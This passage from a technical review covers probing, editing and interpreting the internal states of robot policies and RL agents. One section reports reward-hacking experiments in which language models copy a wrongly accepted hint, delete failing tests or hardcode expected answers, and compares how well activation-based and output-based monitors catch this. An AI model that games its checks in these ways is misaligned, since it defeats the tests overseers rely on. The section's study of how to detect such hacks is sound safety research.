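Other researchers respond to these failures by improving the probe. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that what they call static probes, which decode the present value of a quantity, are insufficient for robots. When a robot lifts a mug, the important quantity is the mug's height after the next movements, which depends on those movements as well as on the current state.

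A static probe predicts the current value of a quantity ψ as w·z, with fixed weights w. An action-conditioned probe predicts the value after a candidate series of movements u:

ψ after u = γ(u)·z

Here γ(u) is a list of weights that depends on the movements. The probe is still linear in the latent state, but each candidate has its own weights.

Jeong and colleagues illustrate this with a simple wheeled robot. Let y be its sideways position in metres and θ its heading in radians, and suppose the latent state is z = (y, θ, 1). If the robot drives a distance D, its new sideways position is approximately

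y + Dθ + T

T is the sideways movement that results from turning during the drive, so γ(u) = (1, D, T). With y = 0 and θ = 0.1, driving 1 metre straight ahead takes the robot 0.1 metres to the side. If it first turns by another 0.2, T is 0.2 and it ends up 0.3 metres to the side. If it turns only after driving, T is 0 and it again ends up 0.1 metres to the side. A static probe for y would give 0 in all three cases.

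The order of the movements matters, so the researchers describe u by its signature, a list of totals that includes order-sensitive ones like T. They prove that, for a broad class of physical systems, there is a latent state from which such probes can predict several quantities to any desired accuracy. The proof does not show that trained robot policies have such a latent state.

To look for one, they ran OpenVLA-OFT on a simulated task with two mugs. In each of 404 situations, they tried 32 chunks of movements, the policy's own and 31 variations on it, restoring the simulator each time. A static probe predicted the current heights of the mugs with an R² of 0.96 and 0.97. When they used its readings to predict the heights after the chunk, R² was 0.64 and 0.62. The action-conditioned probe predicted those later heights with an R² of 0.95 and 0.96.

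Most of this improvement did not require the candidate movements as input. A probe that predicted the change in height from the latent state alone brought the scores to 0.92 for both mugs. This worked because the latent state determines the policy's own chunk, and the other candidates were similar to that chunk. Conditioning on the action therefore helped only slightly for these quantities.

The researchers also used the probes to steer the policy. They calculated how changes to the latent state would alter the movements the head outputs, and used the probe to predict how those movements would affect the quantity. Editing the latent state in the resulting direction raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 test situations. For the height of the white mug, the difference between a strong edit upwards and an equally strong edit downwards was 12.9 mm, the same as for the best direction calculated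 with the simulator. The difference was −2.2 mm for the static probe's direction and −0.6 mm for random directions.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that being able to decode a quantity is not the same as being able to control it. But their edits do not settle whether the policy uses the quantity. The successful direction works by making the arm move differently, which could raise the mug even if the policy does not use the mug's height. Conversely, the static direction could lower the mug because the policy does use its height. If the edit makes the mug seem higher than it is, lifting it less is a sensible response.

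Applying the edits repeatedly while the policy was running changed how close the gripper was to the white mug after 2.4 seconds. The distance was 9 cm with an edit towards the mug, 11.8 cm without an edit and 20 cm with an edit away from it. An edit towards the other mug brought the gripper about 3 cm closer to that mug, but the arm still headed for the white one.

### Decode, edit and run

Researchers need three steps to tell whether a feature is missing or ignored. First, they create situations where the feature and its likely proxies disagree, such as scenes with moved objects, and fit a new probe on data from those situations. Second, they predict what the robot should do after an edit to the network, then make the edit by removing the feature or weakening a competing signal. Third, they let the robot run to the end of the task and compare the result with runs under random edits of equal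 size. The table shows the expected results for the location of a moved object, assuming the arm can reach it.

| | Location missing | Location ignored | Location overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the location | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Removing the location | No change | No change | Fewer reaches |
| Weakening the competing signal | No lasting gain | No lasting gain | More reaches |

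Telling missing, ignored and overridden features apart requires both a probe and edits, because only the probe separates missing features from ignored ones and only the edits separate ignored features from overridden ones. Repairing a missing feature requires a better encoder, repairing an ignored one requires training that rewards its use, and repairing an overridden one may require only a correction while the policy runs. Zhang and colleagues come closest to the full test, but they relied on attention to the object instead of fitting a probe for its location.

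The test is easy to run in simulation, but on a real robot every trial takes time, and someone has to put the objects back. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports 149 trials of one such test on a real arm. It recorded π0.5's activations while the arm performed one task, then copied them into two late layers of the action expert while the arm was supposed to perform another. The arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. It did so in none of 49 trials without copying, and in 1 of 48 with random edits of the same size.

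They then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. With the activations copied, the arm went to the object's old place in all 50 trials, while without copying it went to the new one. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because copying all the activations in such late layers comes close to copying the movements.

These tests took 199 trials for one policy and one pair of tasks, plus 210 trials to establish how well the policy normally worked. The effects were also unusually large. Researchers need about 90 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one from 29 to 64 reaches in 200. Testing three conditions (no edit, the chosen edit and a random edit) in both familiar and altered scenes would take 540 trials for a single feature, or 18 hours of robot time at two minutes per trial.

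Probing is also harder on a real robot, which has no simulator to supply the true positions of objects. Some tests are not feasible there at all. Jeong and colleagues ran nearly 13,000 chunks of movements, 32 from each of 404 starting points, and nobody can reset a real kitchen precisely enough to repeat each starting point exactly. If the policy fails in the same way in simulation and on the robot, researchers can run the full test in simulation and try only the few edits with the largest effects on the robot.

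## Do internal readings reveal faults that reward and behaviour hide?

Probing and editing a policy require labelled data and often hundreds of trials, while reward is already available from every episode. The extra work is worthwhile only if it uncovers something that reward and ordinary behaviour tests miss. To check whether it does, researchers need tasks where they know the true state at every step and the best return any agent could achieve. Allchin built a set of small tasks that meet both conditions.

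### Steering a hidden automaton

A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table δ that gives the next state, δ(q, a), for each state q and input symbol a. One state is the starting state, and some states are accepting. The automaton for parity has two states, even and odd, which record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The symbol 1 switches the state and 0 leaves it unchanged. Even is the starting state and the accepting one.

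Allchin turned such automata into control tasks. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability p, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is in control and how many steps remain, but never the automaton's state. The reward is 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 if not. Most experiments used p = 0.5.

A parity episode of six steps might go as follows.

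| Step | Who chooses | Symbol | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment | 1 | Odd |
| 2 | Agent | 0 | Odd |
| 3 | Environment | 1 | Even |
| 4 | Environment | 0 | Even |
| 5 | Environment | 1 | Odd |
| 6 | Agent | 1 | Even |

The agent earns the reward because at step 6 it correctly represents the state as odd. Without that information, it could only have guessed. Its choice at step 2 made no difference, since it could correct the parity at the end either way.

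The best achievable return follows from backward induction, which starts at the end of the episode. Let V(q, r) be the probability of success from state q with r steps left, if the agent plays perfectly:

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is accepting, otherwise 0

V(q, r) = p × (highest V(δ(q, a), r − 1) for any a) + (1 − p) × (average V(δ(q, a), r − 1) over all a)

Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the best achievable rate, V. In parity with one step left, an agent in control can always reach the even state, and a random symbol reaches it half the time, so V is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from either state. V is also 0.75 for longer episodes, because both possible next states are worth 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so it scores 0.5/0.75 = 0.67.

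### Three readings and an edit

This normalised reward is the first of three readings. Another comes from a linear probe that predicts the automaton's state from the agent's latent state. Allchin usually reports the probe gap, which is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the commonest state. (Recovery divides this gap by the largest gap possible.)

The remaining reading is a supervised capacity test, which serves the same purpose as the encoder trained on labels in the parcel robot's audit. Allchin trained GRUs, the type of recurrent network the agents use, with labels to predict the true state directly. These networks reached an accuracy of 1.00, even in episodes four times as long as those in training. A transformer reached only 0.54 on long parity episodes, so a low probe score for a transformer agent could simply reflect its architecture.

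Allchin also edited some agents' activations towards another state and checked whether the preferred action changed to the correct one for that state under the transition table. Random edits served as a control.

### Reward and state often rise together

The table compares two training methods on parity and mod-3 tasks. In the mod-k tasks, the symbols are the binary digits of a growing number, and the agent succeeds if the final number is divisible by k. A2C is a simpler and weaker algorithm than PPO.

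| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Mod-3: reward | Mod-3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, five times as long | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Agents that Allchin also trained to predict the true state reached probe gaps of 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on mod-3. The weakly trained agents played no better than chance and encoded almost nothing about the state, although their networks could have represented it perfectly. With more training, agents solved mod-3, but A2C did not improve on parity.

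Low reward already showed that the agents had failed in these runs, so the probe did not reveal a hidden fault. Similarly, as the counters got harder, from k = 2 to k = 11, PPO's reward fell from 0.97 to 0.46, and its probe gap fell from 83% to 31% of the gap in agents trained to predict the state.

### Similar failures with different causes

The probe was more useful for explaining failures. In nine tasks, the agent's normalised reward was at least 0.25 below the best possible, and the probe gap across these tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. The lowest value came from an automaton that verifies barcode checksums. The probe could recover almost nothing about the automaton's 20 states from the agent's latent state, although a network trained on labels could identify all of them, so this is a perception gap. The highest came from a task where the sequence has to end in 101. There the probe could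 read the state well but the agent still played poorly, which is a planning gap.

An engineer who saw only the rewards would not know whether to improve the encoder or the head. Across the tasks, the probe gap had only a weak rank correlation with the reward shortfall (−0.29) and with the drop in reward on longer episodes (−0.25). However, both reward measures are crude summaries of behaviour. A better test could compare two histories that end in the same few symbols but call for different actions.

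A planning gap can have more than one cause. Allchin edited the latent states of five agents trained on the 101 task. The chosen edits changed the action as predicted in 4 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% for random edits. Two of the agents were no more sensitive to the chosen edits than to random ones, while the other three seemed to use the state, but not well enough. In seven agents trained to predict the true state, the rates were 32 to 68% for the chosen edits and 0 to 21% for random ones.

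### Automata that never merge two states

Allchin looked for a property of the task that predicts perception gaps before training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is an example, because 1 swaps the two states and 0 leaves both in place. Mod-5 is another, because a new digit b changes the remainder q to (2q + b) mod 5. A 0 takes the remainders 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, and a 1 takes them to 1, 3, 0, 2 and 4.

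If two histories lead to different states of such an automaton, adding the same symbols to both can never lead to the same state, so the agent has to keep track of the state from the start. In mod-2, by contrast, the last digit alone determines the remainder, so the agent can forget all earlier digits.

To test the prediction, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five agents on each. An automaton counted as a perception gap if average recovery was below 0.5, and as a planning gap if recovery was higher but normalised reward was below 0.85.

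| Type of automaton | Perception gap | Planning gap | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 86 | 8 | 9 | 103 |
| Other | 20 | 13 | 17 | 50 |

The agents failed the state probe on 83% of the permutation automata and 40% of the others. The permutation property is therefore a useful warning sign, but its absence does not guarantee that an agent will learn the state.

The result did not depend much on how Allchin probed the agents. When Allchin replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, 103 of the 106 perception gaps remained. Probing during random play confirmed 102 and revealed ten more, which had been hidden because the agents visited a narrow range of states and this inflated the original probe scores. The overall failure rate is less meaningful, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata. The kind expected to be hardest makes up only about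 1% of random automata suitable for the test.

Only 2 of the 106 automata with a perception gap had a normalised reward of at least 0.85, and the median was 0.48. In nearly all of these cases, an engineer could have seen from reward alone that something was wrong. The two exceptions are the most worrying, because the agents may rely on a shortcut that fails in new conditions, as in goal misgeneralization.

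### Why random steps hide the value of early actions

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if higher reward tends to follow it. In parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes the final state equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the agent did before. An early action therefore affects the expected reward only if the agent controls every step after it, or reacts to the random symbols. With ten steps to go and p = 0.5, the agent controls all ten in about 0.1% of episodes (0.5¹⁰).

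For permutation automata in general, Allchin proves an upper limit on the average learning signal that an action receives when s steps remain:

signal ≤ B√n (p + (1 − p)σ)ˢ

Here n is the number of states and B limits how strongly the network's parameters can affect the log-probability of an action. σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol, and is 0 for parity and about 0.81 for mod-5. With p = 0.5, the last factor for mod-5 is 0.905ˢ, which is 0.37 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 30.

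The proof assumes that σ is below 1 and that the agent's later choices do not respond to the earlier action or to the symbols after it. This is plausible at the start of training, before the agent has learned to react. Once it reacts, it can avoid the problem, for example by choosing a 1 to cancel a random 1. The proof therefore gives a reason learning may start slowly, but does not show that it must fail. PPO learned mod-3 well, even though mod-3 is a permutation automaton. The proof also does little to explain the 20 perception gaps in other automata.

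In some tasks, an early action can move the automaton into an accepting state that it never leaves, so the reward still reflects that action. Allchin extracted automata from seven real process logs, including records of loan applications, hospital billing and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents learned all seven. The known practical examples of permutation automata, which are harder to learn, are checksum and divisibility rules.

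### Repairs for the mod-5 counter

Allchin tried several repairs on mod-5. One added a "hold" symbol that leaves the state unchanged, so that an agent in control can stay in an accepting state. Another added an observation at each step that identified the current state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. In a further version, the network also had to predict this observation before receiving it.

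| Change to the task or training | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Hold symbol | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Extra observation | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Extra observation and prediction | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The last version matched the probe gap of agents trained directly on the true state. The prediction task alone did not help when the extra observation was always random, so the agents needed the added information.

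The three repairs led to similar rewards but different probe gaps. In episodes of 65 to 128 steps, agents with the extra observation scored 0.61, while those that also learned to predict it scored 0.80. The probe gap thus pointed to a weakness that reward in shorter episodes had largely hidden. Running longer episodes also exposed this weakness without a probe.

Each of these numbers comes from only three to five training runs. In another set of five runs on the unchanged task, the average reward was 0.72 and the probe gap was 0.24, so the repairs may help less than they appear to in the table.

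These results all come from one author's study of small tasks, and larger ones may behave differently. When Allchin adapted the method to a language model with three billion parameters, training never produced high reward without a decodable state, partly because the model already encoded much of the state before training. Probe accuracy also did not closely track reward. Two snapshots of one agent had similar rewards, 0.96 and 0.86, but probe accuracies of 1.00 and 0.46. Another agent's reward collapsed to 0.06, but its probe accuracy was still 0.78.

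### Reward hacking that the output already shows

Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained a language model with half a billion parameters to solve arithmetic problems. The scoring program also accepted one wrong answer, which the prompt included as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

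A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen copied answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. But comparing the answer with the hint identified every case. Before the model began its answer, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565.

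The researcher then required the model to show its working, hoping to produce a hack that was harder to spot. The model instead learned to solve the problems honestly, so the experiment never tested a probe on a hack that the output concealed.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 173,561 attempts at programming problems. The researchers used prompts that encouraged a language model to take shortcuts, such as deleting a failing test or writing the expected answers into the program. They then compared detectors on honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem.

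| Detector's input | All problems | Model could edit the tests | Model could not edit the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features of the finished files | 0.816 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 22 features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 features and activations | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The values are AUCs. Overall, simple features of the output did almost as well as the activations, but someone had to choose the right ones. The set of 15 features was no better than guessing when the model could not edit the tests. Adding seven features that detect the example inputs and outputs in the code mostly fixed this.

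The activation detector also depended on its training examples. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of those examples, the detector's AUC on that kind of shortcut was only 0.76 to 0.82. Its clearest advantage was that it could read activations before the model finished the files. Three quarters of the way through the model's last turn, it reached an AUC of 0.949.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, also argue that activations give an earlier signal than finished outputs. They trained a monitor to distinguish a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. On models whose training data included reward hacking, its F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.96. The correct labels were another language model's judgments of the finished answers, so this comparison could not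 show that the monitor finds hacks that are not visible in the answers.

Internal readings may also fail to separate faults that look alike. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong answers to mathematics problems. In some cases the problem was beyond the model, in others the attempt could still have succeeded at any point, and in others the attempt became unrecoverable after a particular step. To tell these cases apart, they restarted the model many times from different points in each attempt and checked how often it reached the right answer.

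In this case, testing behaviour more thoroughly with these restarts gave a better diagnosis than probes did. A classifier based on internal activations distinguished problems that were too hard for the model from attempts that one step had ruined, but its AUC was only about 0.05 higher than that of the best method without activations. No single probe located the step that ruined an attempt better than a rule based only on the attempt's length. Two probes on the same activations ranked two types of failure in opposite orders.

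### Measuring whether actions depend on memory

Behaviour tests can sometimes reveal an internal dependence without reading any activations. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, gives an agent two different histories that end in the same observation, then compares its action probabilities:

d = Σ |π(a | o, h₀) − π(a | o, h₁)|

The sum is over all actions a. The observation o is the same in both terms, and h₀ and h₁ are the agent's memories after the two histories. If d is 0, the agent acts the same after both histories, and if d is 2, its possible actions are completely different.

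Suppose a sign at the entrance shows the parcel robot whether the left or the right door is open. Later the robot reaches a junction where it can no longer see the sign. If it turns left with probability 0.9 after a "left" sign and 0.2 after a "right" sign, d is |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4.

Galozy proves that an agent with a low d cannot do well in all conditions. If the two situations require different actions and a wrong action costs at least Δ, then for some mix of the two situations

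return ≤ best return − (Δ/2)(1 − d)

The limit gives no information once d reaches 1. We can tighten it because the probability of any single action differs by at most d/2 between the two histories. The same argument then gives a loss of at least (Δ/2)(1 − d/2), which is 0.15Δ for the robot. Its actual loss is 0.2Δ if every sign points right.

In one experiment, Galozy compared grid-world agents when one of two situations occurred 90% of the time. An agent that always went to the same goal had a high return, although its d was 0. Its return dropped sharply when the frequencies were reversed. An agent that checked which situation it was in did equally well before and after the reversal.

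A useful dependence can also fade during training. Galozy first trained recurrent agents on two equally common situations until d exceeded 1.9, then continued training with one situation in 98% of episodes. Return under the new conditions stayed near its maximum, but d fell to an average of 1.37 and performance in the rare situation declined. Networks with four times as many memory units lost as much of the dependence. The distance between the agents' memories of the two situations also shrank before the failure showed in their returns.

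The measure d can therefore reveal a fault that does not show up in average reward. A tester needs only the agent's action probabilities, but has to know which histories to compare. A low d also does not show whether the agent forgot the sign or remembers it and ignores it, so a probe can still help distinguish the two.

A high d does not mean that the memory is useful, either. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) estimated a related quantity in 37 scenarios where several agents work together. This was I(H; A | O), the information an agent's history H provides about its action A beyond what the current observation O provides. The estimate exceeded the average for shuffled actions in all 37 scenarios, which is a low bar, but agents with memory achieved reliably higher returns than agents without it in only 16. Many agents seem to have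 relied on past information they did not need.

### When an internal reading is worth its cost

An internal reading is most useful when two faults look alike from outside but need different repairs. Suppose the parcel robot stops at closed doors, and its encoder and its head are equally likely to be at fault. Retraining the head takes four days and replacing the encoder takes ten. Engineers who try the head first will need 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 days on average. If they first run a reliable probe that takes one day, they will need 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 days on average.

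The probe takes one day and, in half of all cases, saves four days of work on the head, which is an average saving of two days. If retraining the head took only one day, the engineers would do better to skip the probe and try retraining. The result would also help to locate the fault, as in the method that splits an agent's loss into recognition and decision regret. The probe saves less time if it sometimes gives the wrong answer, and none if it cannot change the choice of repair.

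Probing becomes more useful relative to behavioural tests when a failed trial is dangerous or expensive. Driving a robot towards people would quickly test whether it notices them, but it could injure someone. A probe on recorded images can reveal a perception gap without that risk, and a monitor that reads activations before the robot moves may leave time to stop it.

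## Can a missing feature be found when nobody has named it?

Engineers can only probe for a variable they have thought of. If the parcel robot's engineers leave closed doors off their list, good probe scores for every other variable will not reveal the omission. Several methods need no such list. Some look for contradictions in an agent's estimates of future reward, or for expert decisions that the recorded data cannot explain. Others search the activations for structure. A related method measures how much information a latent state contains about the training level, which requires only the level's number.

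### Two estimates that should agree

A critic can learn to estimate future reward from recorded episodes in two basic ways. The Monte Carlo method, or TD(1), sets the estimate for an observation o to the average return that followed it:

V₁(o) = average of r + γr′ + γ²r″ + …

One-step temporal difference learning, or TD(0), uses only the next reward and its own estimate for the next observation o′:

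V₀(o) = average of r + γV₀(o′)

TD(λ) blends the two for values of λ between 0 and 1. TD(0) relies on the assumption that what happens after o′ does not depend on how the agent got there. If each observation carries all the relevant history, the assumption holds and the two estimates agree. Otherwise V₀(o′) averages over every route to o′, including routes that never pass through o, and the estimates usually differ. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, use this difference to detect missing information.

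Suppose an agent starts on a blue or a red square with equal probability, crosses one grey corridor square and reaches a junction. A treasure worth 1 is up if the start was blue and down if it was red. The agent sees only the colour of its current square and has no memory. At the junction it goes up with probability 2/3, and γ is 1.

| Observation | TD(1) | TD(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue start | 2/3 | 1/2 |
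| Red start | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Corridor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Junction | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agent finds the treasure in two thirds of the episodes that start on blue and one third of those that start on red, so these are the first two TD(1) values. TD(0) works backwards from the junction, which is worth 1/2 on average. The grey corridor is therefore also worth 1/2, and so are both start squares, because they lead to it.

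The lambda discrepancy is the root mean square of the differences, weighted by how often the agent makes each observation. A third of all observations are start squares, where the difference is 1/6, and the difference is zero elsewhere, so the discrepancy is √(1/3 × 1/36) = 0.10. If the agent remembers the start colour, it can tell a junction after blue from a junction after red. With the same choice probabilities, both methods then give 2/3 for every square after blue and 1/3 for every square after red, so the discrepancy falls to zero. Calculating the discrepancy doesn't require anyone to label the colour.

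Some policies produce no discrepancy even when a feature is missing. If the agent goes up exactly half the time, all the estimates are 1/2. If it goes up with any other probability q, TD(1) gives q for the blue square and TD(0) still gives 1/2. Allen and colleagues prove more generally that if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost all policies do. They also prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy if each observation identifies the underlying state.

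The discrepancy does not identify what the agent should remember, and its location can be misleading. In this example, the estimates differ at the start squares, but the agent needs the information at the junction.

### A missed case and a false alarm

Allen and colleagues also describe a task, Parity Check, where the discrepancy is zero for every policy even though the agent needs memory. The agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then a white junction, where it should go up if the two colours belong to the same family (red and pink, or blue and cyan) and down otherwise. All four combinations are equally common, so neither colour alone helps predict the reward, and TD(0) and TD(1) both give an average return of zero after every observation. Giving the agent one bit of memory with random update rules nearly always breaks the symmetry and produces a discrepancy.

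The test can raise false alarms because it concerns predictions of reward, and an actor may not need all the information a critic needs. Suppose a robot presses the same button three times and earns 1 for each press, but its latent state does not include how many presses remain. The returns are 3, 2 and 1, so TD(1) gives an average of 2. Another press follows in two thirds of cases, so TD(0) must satisfy V = 1 + (2/3)V, which gives V = 3. The discrepancy is large even though the robot acts perfectly. In Garcin and colleagues' assembly line, the actor discards the number of parts left, which could trigger the same kind of false alarm.

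The proofs also assume that both estimates have converged. Critics that are still learning can disagree for other reasons.

### Training a memory to remove the discrepancy

Reducing the discrepancy can improve an agent's memory. On several small textbook problems, Allen and colleagues generated random policies, picked the one with the largest discrepancy and adjusted a memory function to reduce that discrepancy. Agents that then learned using this memory earned more reward. In Parity Check, agents without memory never beat random play, while agents with the trained memory did.

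For larger problems, they gave a recurrent PPO agent two critics with different values of λ. Both read the same latent state z, and training added a penalty on their disagreement:

penalty = average of (V_a(z) − V_b(z))²

They tested the agent on Battleship, a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, where the agent has to remember which rocks it has sampled. On all four tasks, over 30 runs each, it learned faster than an ordinary recurrent agent and finished with significantly higher returns. In the larger RockSample, the ordinary agents learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved. Versions with two critics but no penalty never came out best in the hyperparameter search, so having two critics does not explain the gain on its own.

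Allen and colleagues also reconstructed the positions of PacMan's dots from the agents' memory, and the penalty improved the reconstruction. The penalty had improved the memory without labels, but showing what the memory now contained required labels for a named variable, the dots' positions.

A simpler way to look for missing history is to add memory and see whether the return rises. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) show in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that this can mislead. In simulated walking tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state often outperformed memoryless agents that saw all of it, so the recurrent network evidently helped for some reason other than supplying missing information. The paper recommends first comparing agents that differ only in how much of the state they receive.

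Another test needs only recorded observations and actions. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and then checks whether earlier ones help to predict what is left over:

score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history

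If history reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.4, the score is 0.2. In 16 combinations of task and training algorithm, Mysore added noise that carried over from step to step, which makes history useful. As the carry-over grew stronger, the score rose significantly in seven combinations but fell in eight. In tasks with few variables, the flexible first-stage model fit the noise and left nothing for the second stage to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the observations are complete.

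### Estimating what a demonstrator knew

Policies that learn from demonstrations can lack a feature because the recordings lack it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the doctors seem to consider B better and to choose A by mistake in a quarter of cases. But they may instead have chosen well, using information that nobody recorded.

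Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that a decision-maker appears to pursue. Benac and colleagues first fit one reward function r to all episodes and freeze it. Then they let each episode n add its own adjustments, and look for the smallest ones that make the expert's actions look near-optimal:

reward in episode n = r(x, a) + Σ κₖ(x) zₙₖₐ

Here x is the recorded observation and a is the action. Each κₖ is close to 1 near one point in the space of observations and fades to 0 further away, so an adjustment z affects only similar situations. The score is the sum of the absolute adjustments in an episode, averaged over episodes.

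We can work out the doctors' case by hand. In the model, the log-odds of choosing one treatment over the other equal the difference in reward divided by a temperature, which Benac and colleagues set to 0.3. Without blood pressure, the best single reward function predicts B for 75% of patients, which means B has an advantage of 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.33. If the adjusted model must give each actual choice a probability of 95%, the chosen treatment needs an advantage of 0.3 × ln 19 = 0.88. The adjustment is then 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21 for patients who received A and 0.88 − 0.33 = 0.55 for those who received B, with an average of about 0.72 across all patients. With blood pressure in the data, the shared reward could explain every choice and the score would be close to zero.

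Benac and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks with known hidden variables. One hidden variable gave a score of 1.2 when it affected one decision and 1.1 when it affected two. Two independent hidden variables gave 2.7. The score thus rose with the amount of hidden information and changed little with the number of decisions affected. In a cancer treatment simulator, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and 1.65 as the researchers withheld more of the patient's state.

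They also applied it to real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. The score was 13.66 when the model received only the time, 13.56 when it also received weakly predictive variables, and 5.63 when it received all the recorded variables. Even with all the variables, the shared reward matched only 63% of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. The clinicians may have used bedside observations that are not in the dataset, but nobody knows how much information is missing.

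The adjustments can show where information is missing. In the cancer simulator, they were largest around the months in which the shared reward predicted treatment badly. But they do not identify the missing variable, and the method assumes that the experts chose well. Two doctors who treat identical patients differently out of habit would also raise the score. One could look for gaps in an encoder by replacing x with a policy's latent state, but Benac and colleagues expect difficulties when x has many dimensions.

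### A search for value that found the ball

Contrast-consistent search looks for a feature using a logical property the feature should have. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if a position is worth v to one player, it should be worth −v to the other. Dumas and colleagues recorded activations for each moment of play from both players' perspectives. Without using labels, they trained a probe so that its outputs for the two perspectives would sum to zero, and added a loss term to stop it from outputting 0 every time.

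The probe found the value in the last layer of the critic, but in the actor's network it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features satisfy the training objective as well as value does, as does any other feature that reverses when the players swap places. For example, if the ball is on one player's side, it is on the far side for the opponent, so coding the two cases as 1 and −1 makes every pair cancel out. The ball's position is also much more prominent in the activations than value is.

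Changing the weight of the extra term did not help much. Dumas and colleagues considered first removing the ball features from the activations, but they did not test this thoroughly, and someone would have to name those features. They also judged the probes by watching their output alongside the game, without computing a score. The critic was poor, since it rated most positions as nearly even until the ball had passed a player.

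Someone therefore still has to interpret an unlabelled direction and test that interpretation. A reader of their report suggested using artificial positions in which the paddle misses the ball by an increasing distance. Value should fall as the miss becomes certain, while the ball stays on the same side.

### Sparse autoencoders on robot policies

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector x down into a few directions u from a large learned dictionary:

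x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + c Σ αᵢ

The first term keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to x. The second, weighted by c, keeps most of the strengths α at zero, so each direction responds only to certain situations. As with the matrix factorisation of CoinRun activations, labels are needed only to work out what a direction means.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They inspected 120 randomly chosen features and could interpret 95. They then labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised (responding to particular episodes or scenes) and trained a classifier to sort the rest. It classed 97.4% of features as memorised for π0.5 trained on LIBERO and 89.2% for π0.5 trained on DROID, which has 1,545 tasks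 to LIBERO's 130. The figure for OpenVLA was 99.6%.

This is a possible sign of bias towards familiar scenes, and nobody had to specify which scenes. But the classifier also labelled some general features as memorised because the dataset contained few examples of them. Swann and colleagues therefore put more weight on the comparison between datasets than on the percentages.

They also edited two of the general features. One was active when the gripper was above an object, and strengthening it made the robot hover there without grasping. The other was active while the robot carried an object. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

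In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding that nearly all features are memorised. They attribute it partly to averaging all the tokens from each moment into one vector before training the dictionary. Independent evidence indicates that averaging can destroy important distinctions. When *Not All Features Are Created Equal* replaced π0.5's action tokens with a reconstruction based on their average, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction had an R² above 0.95.

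Ahmed and colleagues process each token separately. A feature gets a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if the named fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the name must pass the same test on new episodes. Many features passed, while no single neuron or random direction in OpenVLA passed for any concept. This shows that general features exist, but it does not directly contradict the percentages of Swann and colleagues, because they classified every feature in their dictionaries.

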